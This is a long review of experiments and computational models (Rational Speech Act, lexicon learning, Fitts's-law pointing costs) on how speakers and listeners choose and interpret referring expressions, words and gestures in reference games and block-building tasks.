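The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.99 with the proportions observed in each condition, with estimated reliabilities of 0.79 for size and 0.88 for colour and costs close to zero. This correlation is weaker evidence than it seems for the model's explanation of why colour and size differ, because the researchers estimated the reliabilities from the same descriptions they used to test the model. The effect of varied scenes is a better test, since the model has no separate parameter for it.

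In the experiment on typical colours, the researchers measured part of the meaning independently by asking other participants how typical various objects were of a word. On a scale from 0 to 1, a yellow banana averaged 0.98 as an example of "banana", a brown one 0.66 and a blue one 0.42. Another 61 pairs then played the game with seven kinds of fruit and vegetable in more and less typical colours. The less typical the object, the more often speakers mentioned its colour. Sometimes they called a yellow banana just "banana" even when another banana was in view, presumably trusting the listener to pick the ordinary one. They always mentioned the colour of a blue banana when there was a second banana.

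The best version of the model combined the typicality ratings with estimated reliabilities for colour words and nouns, and its predictions correlated with the results at 0.94. The ratings alone did considerably worse, so they capture only part of what the model needs from a graded meaning.

The remaining experiment, with the same pairs as the one on size and colour, tested how speakers choose nouns. They could call a dog "dalmatian", "dog" or "animal". They mostly used the specific word only when another dog was present, and they chose the broadest one less than 2% of the time, even where it would have been enough. They were more likely to use the specific word when the object was a poor example of the ordinary one, as a panda is of "bear". They also avoided long words, so the model needed a penalty for length, although the effort of typing an extra adjective had made no measurable difference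 to whether people included one.

Listeners picked the wrong object in at most about 2% of trials, so the 0.67 in the table does not predict how often people would misunderstand "the small pin". Degen and colleagues describe the literal listener as a "dummy component" that starts the calculation, and they leave open whether speakers think about listeners when they add a colour.

They also leave open what the graded values stand for. The values do not seem to measure how far people agree about a word. If they did, speakers should add words for materials, such as "wooden", even more readily than colour words, since people consider them more objective, but speakers add them about as rarely as size words. The values also cannot be permanent properties of words, because Degen and colleagues cite an experiment in which the difference between colour and size disappeared once the sizes contrasted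 strongly and the colours barely did.

A rival explanation is that colour words speed up the listener's search. *Color discriminability makes over-specification efficient* defends this view with the example of someone who says "the blue star" when there is only one star in the display. The listener doesn't need the colour to know which object is meant, but may find it sooner by looking for something blue. Both explanations predict more colour words where colours stand out, so the proportion of redundant words can't easily distinguish them. Measuring how quickly listeners find the object would be more informative. In the studies that Degen and colleagues review, redundant words helped listeners in some displays and slowed them down in others.

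Word order is a clearer problem for the original model. Spanish speakers, who usually put the colour after the noun, add fewer unnecessary colours than English speakers. The model multiplies the words' meanings, which gives the same result in either order, so it can't explain the difference, as Degen and colleagues acknowledge. *Modeling cross-linguistic production of referring expressions* (Waldon and Degen, 2021) addresses this by combining graded meanings with a speaker who chooses one word at a time. An early word can then be useful because the listener learns something from it before hearing the rest. Timing could matter for gestures too, since an Instructor may point before, during or after the word that the gesture clarifies.

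There is also some evidence that models can learn this uncertainty rather than having it set by hand. *Color Overmodification Emerges from Data-Driven Learning and Pragmatic Reasoning* (2022) trained neural networks on reference games in which every colour was equally likely to occur with every object. The networks learned to add unnecessary colour words, and added them far more often when they chose their words by simulating a listener. They added colour words most often for ellipses, the shape whose name left the simulated listener most uncertain.

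### Learning a partner's lexicon

A graded meaning can represent uncertainty about whether a pin counts as small, but it stays the same throughout a conversation. Partners who keep talking about the same things change what their words mean. In classic experiments, people describe abstract figures to each other over several rounds. A speaker may begin with "the upside-down martini glass in a wire stand" and, after three to six repetitions, say only "martini". Someone who joins at that point often can't tell which figure she means.

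Hawkins, Franke and colleagues (2021), in *From partners to populations*, model this as learning the partner's lexicon. Each person considers many possible lexicons and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule:

P(ℓ | D) ∝ P(D | ℓ) · P(ℓ)

Here ℓ is a possible lexicon and D is what the partner has said or done so far. The likelihood comes from the RSA equations. A listener who learns which object the speaker meant asks how probable her words would be for that object if she had lexicon ℓ. A speaker who sees which object the listener chose asks how probable that choice would be if he had lexicon ℓ.

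If each of five names stands for a different one of five structures, there are 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 possible lexicons, the same number as in the block-tower model of Maeda and colleagues. If "gate" stands for the arch, the other four names can be matched with the other four structures in 24 ways. A Builder who considers all 120 lexicons equally likely therefore starts with a belief of 24/120, or 0.20, that "gate" means the arch.

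Now the Instructor uses "gate" for the arch. Suppose that this has a likelihood of 0.87 under the lexicons that contain the pairing and 0.13 under the others. The Builder's new belief is

(0.20 × 0.87) ÷ (0.20 × 0.87 + 0.80 × 0.13) = 0.174 ÷ 0.278 = 0.63

Another use raises it to 0.92. The Builder's beliefs about the other names also change, because the lexicons that gain probability are those in which "gate" is already assigned a meaning.

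| Uses of "gate" for the arch | "gate" means the arch | "snake" means the arch | "snake" means the zigzag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.02 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.003 | 0.25 |

Nobody has said "snake" yet, but the Builder has nearly ruled out that it means the arch. This happens because the example allows only one name per structure. Hawkins and colleagues also get a similar effect from pragmatic reasoning, because a speaker who had another good word for the object might have used it.

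Misunderstandings are harder to learn from, because the two partners see different evidence. Suppose the Instructor says "gate" for the arch and the Builder picks the zigzag. Once the Builder finds out what she meant, he has reason to think "gate" means the arch. But she has just seen him pick the zigzag, so she has reason to think that's what the word means to him. If each now adapts to the other, they may misunderstand each other again. In simulations with two objects and two words, pairs usually settled on a shared system anyway, and later choices determined which one. Giving older observations less weight helped, because early errors faded. Pairs who forgot nothing improved quickly but stopped short of perfect agreement, and those who forgot too fast couldn't build up a history.

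### Why messages get shorter

A speaker who is unsure of the listener's lexicon averages her utility over the possibilities:

S(u | t) ∝ exp(α · Σ P(ℓ) · U(u; t, ℓ))

The logarithm in U penalizes misleading the listener much more than leaving him uninformed, so at first the speaker benefits from hedging with several words. Hawkins and colleagues show this with two objects and words that may each mean either one. If the speaker uses two words and the listener takes both to mean the target, he identifies it. If he takes both to mean the other object, he is misled. If the words conflict, he ignores them and considers the two objects equally likely.

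Suppose a listener who understands gives the target a probability of 0.99, and one who is misled gives it 0.01. The table shows the average log-probability of the target if the two words are independent.

| Speaker's belief that each word means the target | One word | Two words | Gain from the extra word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | −2.08 | −1.28 | 0.80 |
| 0.75 | −1.16 | −0.55 | 0.61 |
| 0.95 | −0.24 | −0.09 | 0.15 |

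If the extra word carries a penalty of 0.3, it is worth saying until the speaker's belief in each word reaches about 0.90, after which one word is better. Each success with the two-word description raises her belief in both words, so she can eventually use just one. Once she happens to use one word alone and it works, that success is further evidence for that word only, so she tends to keep using it. In 1,000 simulated conversations, the average length of a description fell from about 1.5 words to about 1.

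Hawkins and colleagues compare this with simpler accounts in which speakers repeat whatever worked. Those accounts have trouble explaining why a short description would replace a long one that had succeeded. The effects of feedback also favour the view that speakers learn about their partner. In older experiments, speakers kept their descriptions long when told that the listener was making errors, and people who repeatedly described the same figures for an imaginary future partner didn't shorten their descriptions at all. Maeda and colleagues found similar shortening in instructions for building towers, where the Instructor could check what the Builder had built.

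### What carries over to a new partner

A speaker who has taught one person to understand "martini" can't assume that a stranger will. But if she treated everyone as a complete stranger, no name would ever spread beyond two people. Hawkins and colleagues resolve this with two levels of belief. Each partner *k* has a lexicon ℓₖ, and the community has a general tendency Θ (theta) from which individual lexicons vary:

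P(ℓₖ, Θ | Dₖ) ∝ P(Dₖ | ℓₖ) · P(ℓₖ | Θ) · P(Θ)

A newcomer learns a lot about a partner's lexicon from one conversation but only a little about Θ, since the partner may be unusual. She learns more about Θ when several partners use a name in the same way. Suppose, to simplify, that she starts by considering every rate at which people might use "martini" for the figure, from 0 to 100%, equally likely. The probability she assigns to her first partner using it is then 1/2. Once she is sure that this partner uses it, the probability for the next partner is 2/3. It rises to 3/4 after two such partners and 4/5 after three. The probability would stay at 1/2 if she learned about each partner separately, and it would jump to nearly 1 after the first partner if she assumed that everyone shared a single lexicon.

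These three ways of learning predict different description lengths when a speaker meets a new partner. With a single shared lexicon, she would keep using her short names. With separate lexicons, she would go back to the same long descriptions with each new partner. With two levels, she would lengthen her descriptions for each new partner, but by less as she meets more people.

To test this, Hawkins and colleagues recruited 92 people and divided them into 23 groups of four. Each person played 16 trials with each of the other three in turn, typing descriptions of the same four abstract figures. Descriptions got shorter over the trials with each partner, then grew by roughly half (0.43 in log words) when the partner changed. The opening descriptions also got shorter from one partner to the next, by about a fifth each time. Only the two-level model consistently predicted this whole pattern.

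The researchers acknowledge that practice could explain part of this. Someone who keeps a separate lexicon for each partner but gets better at describing figures would also lengthen her descriptions for a new partner and start a little shorter each time. The best evidence against this explanation is that people in the same group came to use more of the same words, even when they weren't currently paired, while different groups settled on different words. General practice wouldn't produce vocabularies specific to each group. There was also no significant drop in agreement when people first changed partners, although a drop would be expected if they had carried their old names over unchanged. This is weaker evidence because a small drop could have gone undetected.

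### Names as specific as the task requires

Pragmatic reasoning also affects how broadly a new name applies. If a speaker uses an unfamiliar word for a light blue square while a dark blue square is in view, the word probably means something narrower than "blue square", which would not tell the two apart. If the only other object is red, the word could still mean "blue square", and this broader meaning would let the partners get by with fewer words.

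Hawkins and colleagues tested this with made-up words such as "niwa", analysing 127 pairs who completed the game. Some pairs always had to tell apart objects that differed only in fine detail, some never had to, and some had a mixture. Pairs who always needed fine distinctions used an average of 8.3 different words per round for the eight objects, compared with 5.5 for pairs who never needed them. When asked afterwards what the words meant, people who never needed fine distinctions reported an average of 2.3 words that covered two objects, compared with 0.04 for those who always did.

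The simulations reproduced the difference between conditions but not all the details. People took longer than the simulated pairs to agree when they needed fine distinctions. They also began with many words and later dropped some if they didn't need them. Neither of the first two priors over lexicons reproduced this pattern. After noticing the mismatch, the researchers tried another prior, which came closer. They present their simulations as tests of qualitative predictions and don't fit the model to the data.

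The computation needed to learn whole lexicons also grows quickly with the number of structures. With one name per structure, five structures allow 120 lexicons and ten allow more than 3.6 million. Hawkins and colleagues had to approximate the update by random sampling in their larger simulations.

They expect people to learn gestures in the same way as words, but from different starting points. A Builder who sees someone trace an arch in the air has a good idea of what it means before any learning, whereas the word "niwa" could mean anything. In the example, the traced arch might start at 0.70 where a new word starts at 0.20, and a single use would then take it to 0.94. The two experiments can't test this, because all the participants communicated through a chat box.

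## What reference games with people show

The speaker and listener equations make separate predictions, and Frank and Goodman's 2012 experiment tested each on different people. They recruited 745 participants in the United States through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant saw one set of three objects, which differed in two features such as colour and shape, and answered one question by dividing 100 points between the options. In the speaker condition, 206 people bet on which word someone would use for a particular object. In the listener condition, 263 people bet on which object a speaker meant by a word such as "blue". In the salience condition, 276 people bet on which object an unfamiliar word referred to. Their bets showed which objects stood out, and these results supplied the prior.

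The model had no adjustable parameters, because α was fixed at 1 and all words had the same cost. Its predictions correlated with the speakers' average bets at 0.98 and with the listeners' at 0.99. The salience bets alone correlated with the listeners' bets at only 0.19.

### Why a correlation of 0.99 can mislead

Many of the predictions in such a game follow from word meanings alone. With a blue square, a blue circle and a green square, there are 12 combinations of word and object. The pragmatic listener gives eight of them a probability of exactly 0 or 1, and anyone who knows the words will match those eight.

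Suppose participants are purely literal, so that on hearing "blue" they choose the blue square and the blue circle equally often. Their choices over all 12 combinations of word and object would still correlate with the pragmatic listener's predictions at 0.99. Even if they drew the inference backwards, favouring the blue circle by 60 to 40 where the model favours the blue square by the same margin, the correlation would be 0.95.

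When Frank and Goodman left out the predictions of 0 and 100, the listeners' correlation was still 0.87. That is better evidence, but the remaining predictions depend on the prior as well as on the model of the speaker. If one object stands out strongly, a listener who never thinks about the speaker will favour it too.

Sikos, Venhuizen and colleagues (2021), in *Reevaluating pragmatic reasoning in language games*, examined the items in the 2012 materials. In about a third of them, the word fitted only one object. In another 40%, reasoning about the speaker could not help. The speaker model made a difference only in the remaining items, about a quarter of the total.

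### RSA against a literal listener

Sikos and colleagues then ran three experiments to find out what the speaker model adds. They compared RSA at α = 1 with a literal listener who uses the measured prior. This literal listener is the same as RSA with α set to zero and false words still excluded.

The first experiment had 3,374 participants, each of whom completed one trial as speaker, listener or salience judge. The objects were fish, boots, tables and mitts in four colours, arranged in 24 kinds of trial. RSA again fitted the listeners well, with a correlation of 0.87, but the literal listener did slightly better at 0.89. Without the predictions of 0 and 100, the correlations fell to 0.52 for RSA and 0.61 for the literal listener. In the eight kinds of trial where the two models disagree, the correlations were 0.69 for RSA and 0.84 for the literal listener.

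One of these trials shows that RSA can fit well even when its speaker model shifts the prediction away from the object most listeners choose. The listener sees two identical blue boots and a blue mitt, and hears "blue". A speaker who meant the mitt could have said "mitt", so RSA treats "blue" as evidence for the boots. If the three objects were equally likely beforehand, RSA would give the mitt only 24%. But the mitt is the odd one out, and 69% of people in the salience task picked it. With that as the prior, RSA gives the mitt 58% and the literal listener gives it 69%, while 79% of actual listeners chose it. RSA favours the mitt only because the prior outweighs the inference about the speaker.

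The blue boot, blue mitt and green boot are a fairer test, because none of them stood out much. They have the same structure as the blue square, blue circle and green square, so both "blue" and "boot" should lead a pragmatic listener to the blue boot. Qing and Franke had already used this arrangement with squares and circles in *Variations on a Bayesian Theme* (2015). The table gives the percentage of people who chose the object that no single word identifies. The predictions come from applying the equations, with α = 1, to each experiment's average salience judgements. Experiments 1 to 3 are by Sikos and colleagues, and the Experiment 2 figures are from its trials with boots and mitts.

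| Experiment | Word heard | People | Literal listener | RSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qing and Franke | Colour | 64% | 30% | 39% |
| Qing and Franke | Shape | 35% | 18% | 24% |
| Experiment 1 | Colour | 49% | 51% | 61% |
| Experiment 1 | Shape | 46% | 58% | 67% |
| Experiment 2 | Colour | 64% | 54% | 64% |
| Experiment 2 | Shape | 45% | 50% | 60% |
| Experiment 3 | Colour | 61% | 42% | 52% |
| Experiment 3 | Shape | 37% | 44% | 54% |

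After a colour word, RSA comes closer to people's choices than the literal listener does in three of the four experiments. After a shape word, the literal listener comes closer in all three experiments by Sikos and colleagues. Neither model can explain the difference between colour and shape, since the two words are equally informative. Sikos and colleagues suggest that people expect a noun when someone names an object with a single word, so an adjective surprises them and makes them think about why the speaker chose it. They add that building this expectation into the speaker model wouldn't obviously help.

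People may not reason hard about a one-question online task, so Sikos and colleagues designed their third experiment to be more engaging. They told 811 participants that a villain had planted a bomb and that a colleague on the bomb squad was sending the word. Participants rated this version as more engaging (88 out of 100, compared with 81 for the plain version), but the results barely changed. The stakes were still fictional and participants had already found the plain version engaging, so the experiment doesn't show what listeners would do if a mistake had real consequences.

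Qing and Franke's results are harder to reconcile with a purely literal listener. Franke's online tutorial *Bayesian data analysis* gives the raw counts. The object that RSA favours was the least noticeable of the three, with 30 of 240 salience choices, compared with 139 for the one with a unique colour. A literal listener who used these choices as a prior would pick the RSA-favoured object only 18% of the time after a shape word, but people picked it about twice as often. The experiment can't show whether they reasoned about the speaker or gave less weight to salience once they had heard a real word.

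How well RSA fits compared with the literal listener also depends on the prior the modeller uses. For the colour word, 115 of 180 people chose the object that RSA favours. If the prior makes all the objects equally likely, this result is about 640 times as probable under RSA at α = 1 as under the literal listener. For the shape word, 62 of 179 did, and under the same assumptions this result is more than two million times as probable under the literal listener as under RSA. With the measured prior, RSA's predictions are closer to people's choices than the literal listener's for both words.

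Qing and Franke studied this kind of sensitivity. According to Linglib, they compared a family of models that vary along three dimensions, including Frank and Goodman's model. One dimension is whether the speaker expects a literal listener to treat the objects as equally likely or to favour the noticeable ones. The experiments in *Biases and labeling in iterative pragmatic reasoning* also found that perceptual salience has a strong influence.

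RSA models sometimes do better than simpler ones. Bohn et al. (2022) used an RSA-style model to predict how 694 adults and 243 children aged three to five would combine different kinds of information about what a speaker meant, including common ground. The full model explained their choices better than versions in which people ignored one kind of information. This supports the idea that even young children combine several kinds of information, though it doesn't show that they reason about a speaker who is reasoning about them.

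### Speakers do better than listeners

In the same experiments, people were good at choosing informative words. When Sikos and colleagues asked for a word for the blue mitt, 94% chose "mitt" over "blue", and 90% chose "green" over "boot" for the green boot. The speaker equation at α = 1 predicts only 67% in each case. A correlation doesn't reveal this gap, because it measures how closely predictions and responses follow a straight line, whatever its slope. Speakers in Qing and Franke's experiment also chose the informative word more often than α = 1 predicts. By Franke's counts, they chose it 135 times out of 144 when it was a shape word and 119 out of 144 when it was a colour word. If α and a general preference for shape words are the only influences, α is about 3.

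Listeners in the first experiment by Sikos and colleagues could have inferred more from speakers' word choices than they did. Speakers said "blue" for the blue boot 32% of the time but for the blue mitt only 6% of the time. A listener who knew these figures and considered the objects equally likely should take "blue" to mean the boot with a probability of 0.32 ÷ (0.32 + 0.06), or 84%. By the same reasoning, "boot" should mean the blue boot 87% of the time. Actual listeners chose the blue boot 49% of the time when they heard "blue" and 46% of the time when they heard "boot".

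But choosing between two words is an easy form of speaking. In *Are we Bayesian referring expression generators?*, Gatt, van Gompel and colleagues (2013) questioned whether speakers choose words by how useful they are for identifying the object, and compared the 2012 model with models of how people produce longer descriptions. Speakers who can say as much as they like often add words that the basic model treats as useless, such as the redundant colour words that Degen and colleagues studied.

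The speaker equation fails more clearly in Yung, Jungbluth and Demberg's study of discourse connectives, where speakers avoided ambiguity only when the possible continuations were displayed. RSA predicts that speakers would make the same choice without the display if they had the same continuations in mind. One reply is that they didn't, which would save the equation but limit it to cases where speakers have the alternatives in mind, as in reference games, where the experimenter always puts them on the screen.

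### Averages and individuals

If 60% of listeners choose the object that RSA favours, each of them might lean slightly towards it, or a few might be certain while the rest guess. Franke and Degen (2016), in *Reasoning in Reference Games*, tried to distinguish these possibilities by giving each person 66 trials. The objects were robots and monsters wearing hats or scarves, and the only messages available were four pictures: a green monster, a purple monster, a red hat and a blue hat.

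In a simple trial, the listener receives a message showing a red hat and sees two objects wearing one, a robot and a green monster. The robot is the better guess, because a speaker who meant the monster could have sent the message showing a green monster, while no message shows a robot. A listener can work this out even if he thinks the speaker picks true messages at random, because such a speaker would always send the red hat for the robot but only half the time for the monster.

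A complex trial requires more reasoning. The listener receives the message "green monster" and sees two green monsters, one in a red hat and one in a blue hat, along with a robot in a red hat. The speaker could have sent the monster's hat instead, so a speaker who picks at random would be equally likely to send "green monster" for either one. But "blue hat" would have identified a single monster, while "red hat" would also have fitted the robot. A speaker who wanted to be understood therefore had more reason to send "green monster" for the monster in the red hat. Only a listener who expects the speaker to be informative can make this inference.

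The 51 listeners in the analysis chose the predicted object in 77% of simple trials and 57% of complex ones. On trials where two objects were identical, they chose the one labelled as the target 46% of the time. After the researchers fitted α and an error rate for each group, RSA's predictions had a correlation of 0.997 with the averages for the listeners and for a separate group of 50 speakers.

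The individual responses looked quite different. Franke and Degen estimated that about 30% of listeners were literal, 56% assumed a speaker who picks true messages at random, and only 14% were full RSA pragmatic listeners. If that 14% always solved the complex trials and everyone else guessed, the average would be the observed 57%, but nobody would choose the target 57% of the time. Even a hypothesis that let 5% of listeners differ from the rest did far worse than the mixture. RSA described the speakers better. Franke and Degen classed about 84% of them as pragmatic, and the data slightly favoured the hypothesis that 95% were, but counted strongly against 99%.

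These proportions vary between studies. *The Role of Reinforcement Learning in Pragmatic Reasoning Tasks* (Duff, Mayn and Demberg, 2026) reviews a later version of the game with 254 people and plain coloured shapes. About 34% responded literally, 26% solved only the simple trials and 40% solved both kinds. Estimates of how many people are fully pragmatic therefore range from one in seven to two in five, depending on the materials and how researchers sort people.

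Scores alone can also misrepresent how someone reasons. *High Performance on a Pragmatic Task May Not Be the Result of Successful Reasoning* argues that people can reach the predicted answer without the reasoning the task is meant to test, and recommends asking them to explain their choices. *Sources of individual variability in a pragmatic reference game* describes participants who weren't guessing but never chose the target, because on receiving the message "red" they picked the only object that wasn't red.

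### The listener's opinion of the speaker

Some of the variation may come from what listeners believe about the speaker. In *Beliefs About the Speaker's Reasoning Ability Influence Pragmatic Interpretation*, Mayn, Loy and Demberg (2025) used only unambiguous trials and simple trials of the kind described above. They told participants that the messages came either from an adult or from a four-year-old. People drew the pragmatic inference more often, and more strongly, when they thought the sender was an adult.

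Mayn and colleagues model this with a weight *w*, the listener's probability that the speaker always chooses the best message. With probability 1 − *w*, she picks a true message at random. In a simple trial, a speaker who means the target has only one true message. One who means the competitor sends that message with probability (1 − *w*)/2. If the two objects are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

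L(target | message) = 1 ÷ (1 + (1 − w)/2) = 2/(3 − w)

The result is 1 when the listener fully trusts the speaker's reasoning, 0.80 when *w* is one half, and 2/3 when he thinks she picks at random. It can't fall below 2/3, so the model doesn't cover people who divide their points evenly whoever sent the message. Mayn and colleagues use the literal listener for those people instead. They also found large differences between participants within each condition, so beliefs about the speaker are at most part of the explanation.

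### Effort and persistence

Duff and colleagues propose that many listeners are capable of the full inference but use it only after simpler methods fail. In their computer simulation, a listener first looks for objects that literally match the message, which takes about one second. If two match, the listener can guess or try a more demanding strategy. Reasoning about a speaker who picks at random takes about 3.5 seconds, and reasoning about an informative speaker about 4. The simulated listener learns by reinforcement, becoming more likely to reuse a strategy that singles out one object and less likely to reuse one that fails. Listeners differ in how strongly they respond to failure and in how long they persist before guessing.

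Duff and colleagues gave 149 people 36 trials of a reference game and told them after each one whether they had been right. Over the session, accuracy rose from 63% to 74% on simple trials and from 56% to 59% on complex ones. The researchers measured persistence by comparing how long people spent on unsolvable anagrams with how long they spent on easy ones. More persistent people did better in the reference game. People who learned more from failure in a separate task also tended to do better, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect.

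The link with persistence fits the theory, but haste could also explain it. Someone hurrying through a paid online study will give up quickly on an impossible anagram and will also guess in the reference game. Duff and colleagues partly accept this, since they think persistence in a given task depends on motivation. Their simulation predicted responses better than a mixture of RSA listeners did, though it overestimated how much the two traits matter.

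### Whether RSA describes a mental process

One reply to all these results is that RSA was meant only as a computational-level theory, which specifies the problem a listener faces and the best solution but leaves open how people reach that solution or how close they come. Sikos and colleagues offer this reading themselves. They suggest that people could use the literal listener as a shortcut in place of the full calculation, and that psychologists should ask when people think the full calculation is worth the effort.

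Franke and Degen raise a problem for this reply. If half the people in a group seek risk and half avoid it to the same degree, the group is neutral about risk on average. A theorist could show that neutrality is the best policy, but the theory would describe nobody in the group. Similarly, RSA might match the average listener without matching any actual one. Franke and Degen think computational-level theories should allow for different kinds of reasoners, partly because a speaker can predict her listener better if she knows how deeply he reasons. They don't conclude that such theories are mistaken.

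The reply also risks excusing any result, because any failure to draw the inference can be explained as saving effort. Duff and colleagues acknowledge this problem and try to avoid it by specifying the shortcuts in enough detail to predict things that RSA doesn't, such as response times and links with unrelated tasks. Some of these predictions held. Correct answers took a median of 1.7 seconds on unambiguous trials, 3.1 on simple ones and 3.7 on complex ones, which suggests that the inference takes extra work. Others failed, including the prediction that correct answers would come slightly faster on complex trials than on simple ones.

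The shortcut account is plausible for listeners, since a wrong guess in these games has no real consequences. But ignoring the speaker makes listeners much less accurate, as the 84% calculation shows, so the account implies that they should reason more when mistakes matter more. These studies didn't test that. For speakers, the computational reading is less necessary, because most of them choose roughly as the equation predicts. That doesn't show that they simulate a listener, because they could make the same choices by checking which word fits the fewest objects.

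### The limits of one question and a few words

Asking each person only one question prevents them from learning a partner's habits or discovering through practice what the experimenter is after. The results therefore show that most people, without training, choose the more informative of two words for a visible object, and that listeners sometimes favour the object that lacks a better description. But with only one choice per person, it is impossible to tell partial confidence from a mixture of people. A result of 60% could mean that everyone leans slightly towards the answer, or that a fifth of them know it and the rest guess.

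These inferences depend heavily on the fixed vocabulary. In the simple trial with the robot, the listener can rule out the green monster only because the experimenter provided no message for "robot". If the speaker could have said "robot", both candidates would have had an unambiguous message, and the red hat message would again fit them equally well. People giving real instructions don't choose from a fixed list of messages. An Instructor who says "the red one" could have said "the long one", tapped the block or picked it up, and the Builder has to guess which of these the Instructor considered.

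Researchers also can't learn much from these games about how speakers decide whether a longer description is worth the effort, because every message is one word or one picture. The listener can't ask which boot the speaker meant or hold one up to check, and the speaker never sees the listener's mistakes. With only one exchange, partners can't shorten a description through repeated use or agree on a name for a tower. Researchers have to let people talk, point and build together to see how they use these options.

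## How people divide an instruction between speech and gesture

An Instructor can save words by saying "here" and pointing at a square, or she can name the square and point at it anyway. If people only wanted to save effort, they would gesture more when speaking got harder and speak more when gesturing got harder. Researchers call this prediction the trade-off hypothesis.

*The interplay between gesture and speech in the production of referring expressions* (de Ruiter, Bangerter and Dings, 2012) tested whether people gesture more when speaking gets harder. In each pair, a director identified targets for a matcher in an array that both could see. Some targets were easier to describe than others, and the director had already described some once or twice, while others were new. The researchers also varied whether the partners could see each other. None of these factors had a systematic effect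 on the number of gestures per 100 words.

The number of gestures can fall while the rate stays steady. Suppose a director uses 40 words and four gestures for a new target, then ten words and one gesture when it comes up again. The rate is ten gestures per 100 words both times. The steady rate therefore suggests that the amount people gesture rises and falls with the amount they say, and that gesture doesn't replace speech. De Ruiter and colleagues conclude that people convey the same information in both channels because it helps them communicate. *Imposing Cognitive Constraints on Reference Production* (2016) describes a looser connection, in which people may plan speech and gesture together but the two then unfold independently.

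### What pointing costs

The other half of the hypothesis calls for a measure of how hard it is to gesture. In *Generating Multimodal References*, van der Sluis and Krahmer take one from Fitts's law, an empirical rule about hand movements. Reaching a target gets harder as the distance grows and as the target shrinks:

cost of pointing = log₂(A/W + 1)

Here A is the distance the hand has to travel and W is the width of the target. They compare a pointing hand to a flashlight, which lights up only the target when held close to the table but also lights up its neighbours from further back. Precise pointing therefore takes more effort, because the hand has to travel further.

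One example is a row of chess pieces, each 1 cm wide. The hand must move 15 cm to point precisely at a knight, 7 cm to point roughly and 3 cm to point very roughly, which gives costs of 4, 3 and 2. The name of a piece has a cost of 0, a colour 1 and a spatial relation 2, so "the black knight to the right of a pawn" has a total cost of 3. "This knight" with a very rough gesture has a cost of only 2, and it is enough if no other knight is in the area the gesture indicates. A program that looks for the lowest-cost description that fits only the target will then choose it. If the hand had to move much further, the program would use words alone.

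Unlike an RSA speaker, who can accept some risk of misunderstanding to save effort, the program always produces a description that fits only one object. It chooses the description that meets this requirement with the least effort, so it never includes redundant information.

To compare the program with people, van der Sluis and Krahmer asked 20 Dutch speakers to identify shapes and photographs on a screen by speech and gesture. Ten stood close enough to touch the screen, and eight of them said only "this one" or nothing. The other ten stood 2.5 metres away, where a gesture could show only which of two groups contained the target. These speakers also named shapes, colours and locations.

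Another 20 people had to find 30 countries on a world map. They held a stick, and although nobody told them to point with it, all of them pointed at every country. Those at a distance again used many more words. For small countries they also pointed at neighbouring ones, and one person identified Portugal partly as being next to "the pinkish Spain".

These results support only part of the trade-off hypothesis. People spoke more when pointing worked less well, but they didn't point less. Distance also doesn't test effort well, because pointing a stick at a map from across a room is easy. But the gesture is less informative from there, so any speaker who wanted to be understood would add words. People at a distance also said more than they needed to, which the program never does. Van der Sluis and Krahmer suggest that these speakers weren't sure their gestures were clear enough. Degen and colleagues'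 graded meanings explain redundant adjectives in a similar way.

### Block towers described in writing

People in these experiments described each thing only once or a few times. Maeda and colleagues followed pairs through repeated building tasks, beginning with an online experiment without gestures. In each of 12 trials, the Instructor saw a scene with two towers, each made of four domino-shaped blocks, and typed messages of up to 100 characters. The Builder placed blocks on an empty grid and couldn't reply, but the Instructor saw each placement as it happened. The trials were divided into four repetitions, each showing every combination of two from a set of three towers once.

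The researchers recruited 73 pairs and analysed 49. They excluded the other 24 because they had missed an accuracy threshold set in advance, or had reported being confused or not fluent in English. The results therefore describe pairs who could do the task, and probably overstate how well a typical pair would do.

Accuracy, measured by F1 score, rose from 0.88 in the first repetition to 0.98 in the last. The score penalises both missing and extra blocks and equals 1 for a perfect copy. With eight blocks, 0.88 corresponds to about one misplaced block. Instructors also sent fewer messages and used fewer words. One instructor began with "two blocks placed horizontally side by side" and by the last repetition called the tower an "upside down U".

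Four annotators who didn't know the hypotheses counted references to blocks and to whole towers, and agreed well (an intraclass correlation of 0.83). Block references fell from 7.3 to 3.6 per trial, while tower references rose from 0.6 to 1.1. One tower reference can replace four block references, so the first messages covered 7.3 + 4 × 0.6 = 9.7 blocks per trial, more than the eight in the scene, and the last ones covered 3.6 + 4 × 1.1 = 8.0. Instructors may have named towers in addition to giving block-by-block directions at first, and later named towers in place of those directions, though corrections could also explain the early surplus.

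Different pairs' vocabularies became less alike over the session. Practice alone is unlikely to explain this, as with the groups that Hawkins and colleagues studied. But here nobody changed partners, so the experiment can't distinguish a convention between two people from one person's habit. An Instructor might have settled on "upside down U" no matter who was building.

### Adding a voice and a pair of hands

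In their second experiment, Maeda and colleagues had 20 pairs build three LEGO towers in the lab, each made of three blocks. One tower was shaped like a C and one like an L. The third, which the researchers labelled TREE, was three-dimensional and had no obvious name. Each tower appeared once in each of four repetitions, always in a new combination of position and orientation on a two-by-two grid.

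The partners sat in separate rooms and wore augmented-reality headsets. The Instructor saw a virtual model of the tower and recorded a message of up to two minutes. The Builder heard her voice and saw a three-dimensional copy of her hands over his table, from her point of view. This removed the viewpoint errors that Herbort and colleagues measured in pointing. In pilot tests with a third-person view, people had faced questions like "my left or your left?" After each step, the Instructor received a photograph of what the Builder had made and could send another message.

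Neither partner could see the other's face or eyes, and the Builder couldn't speak. He therefore learned about the tower only from the Instructor's voice and hands, apart from being told at the end of a trial whether it was correct. But he also couldn't nod, hesitate or ask which block she meant, as people at the same table would. Maeda and colleagues note that people adapt their language less when feedback is delayed, so changes might be faster face to face.

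The success rate, which counts messages rather than towers, rose from 74% to 98%. A tower that the Builder got right on the second attempt could therefore still lower the rate. Instructions got shorter by about 13 seconds with each repetition and lost about 25 words per tower. TREE took the most words and L the fewest, but the gap narrowed.

The experiment had no voice-only comparison group, so it can't show how much the gestures contributed to this improvement. Maeda and colleagues cite earlier assembly experiments in which pairs who could also gesture finished significantly faster than pairs who could only speak.

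Instructors started naming whole towers early. The researchers report that 86.7% of Instructors used such a name in the first repetition, but 86.7% of 20 people isn't a whole number. The figure would fit 52 of the 60 trials. Over the session, people said "C" 82 times and "L" 29 times. They called TREE a "T" 36 times, a "cross" 21 times and a "tree" four times. Some pairs preferred "alligator" or "crocodile" for the C.

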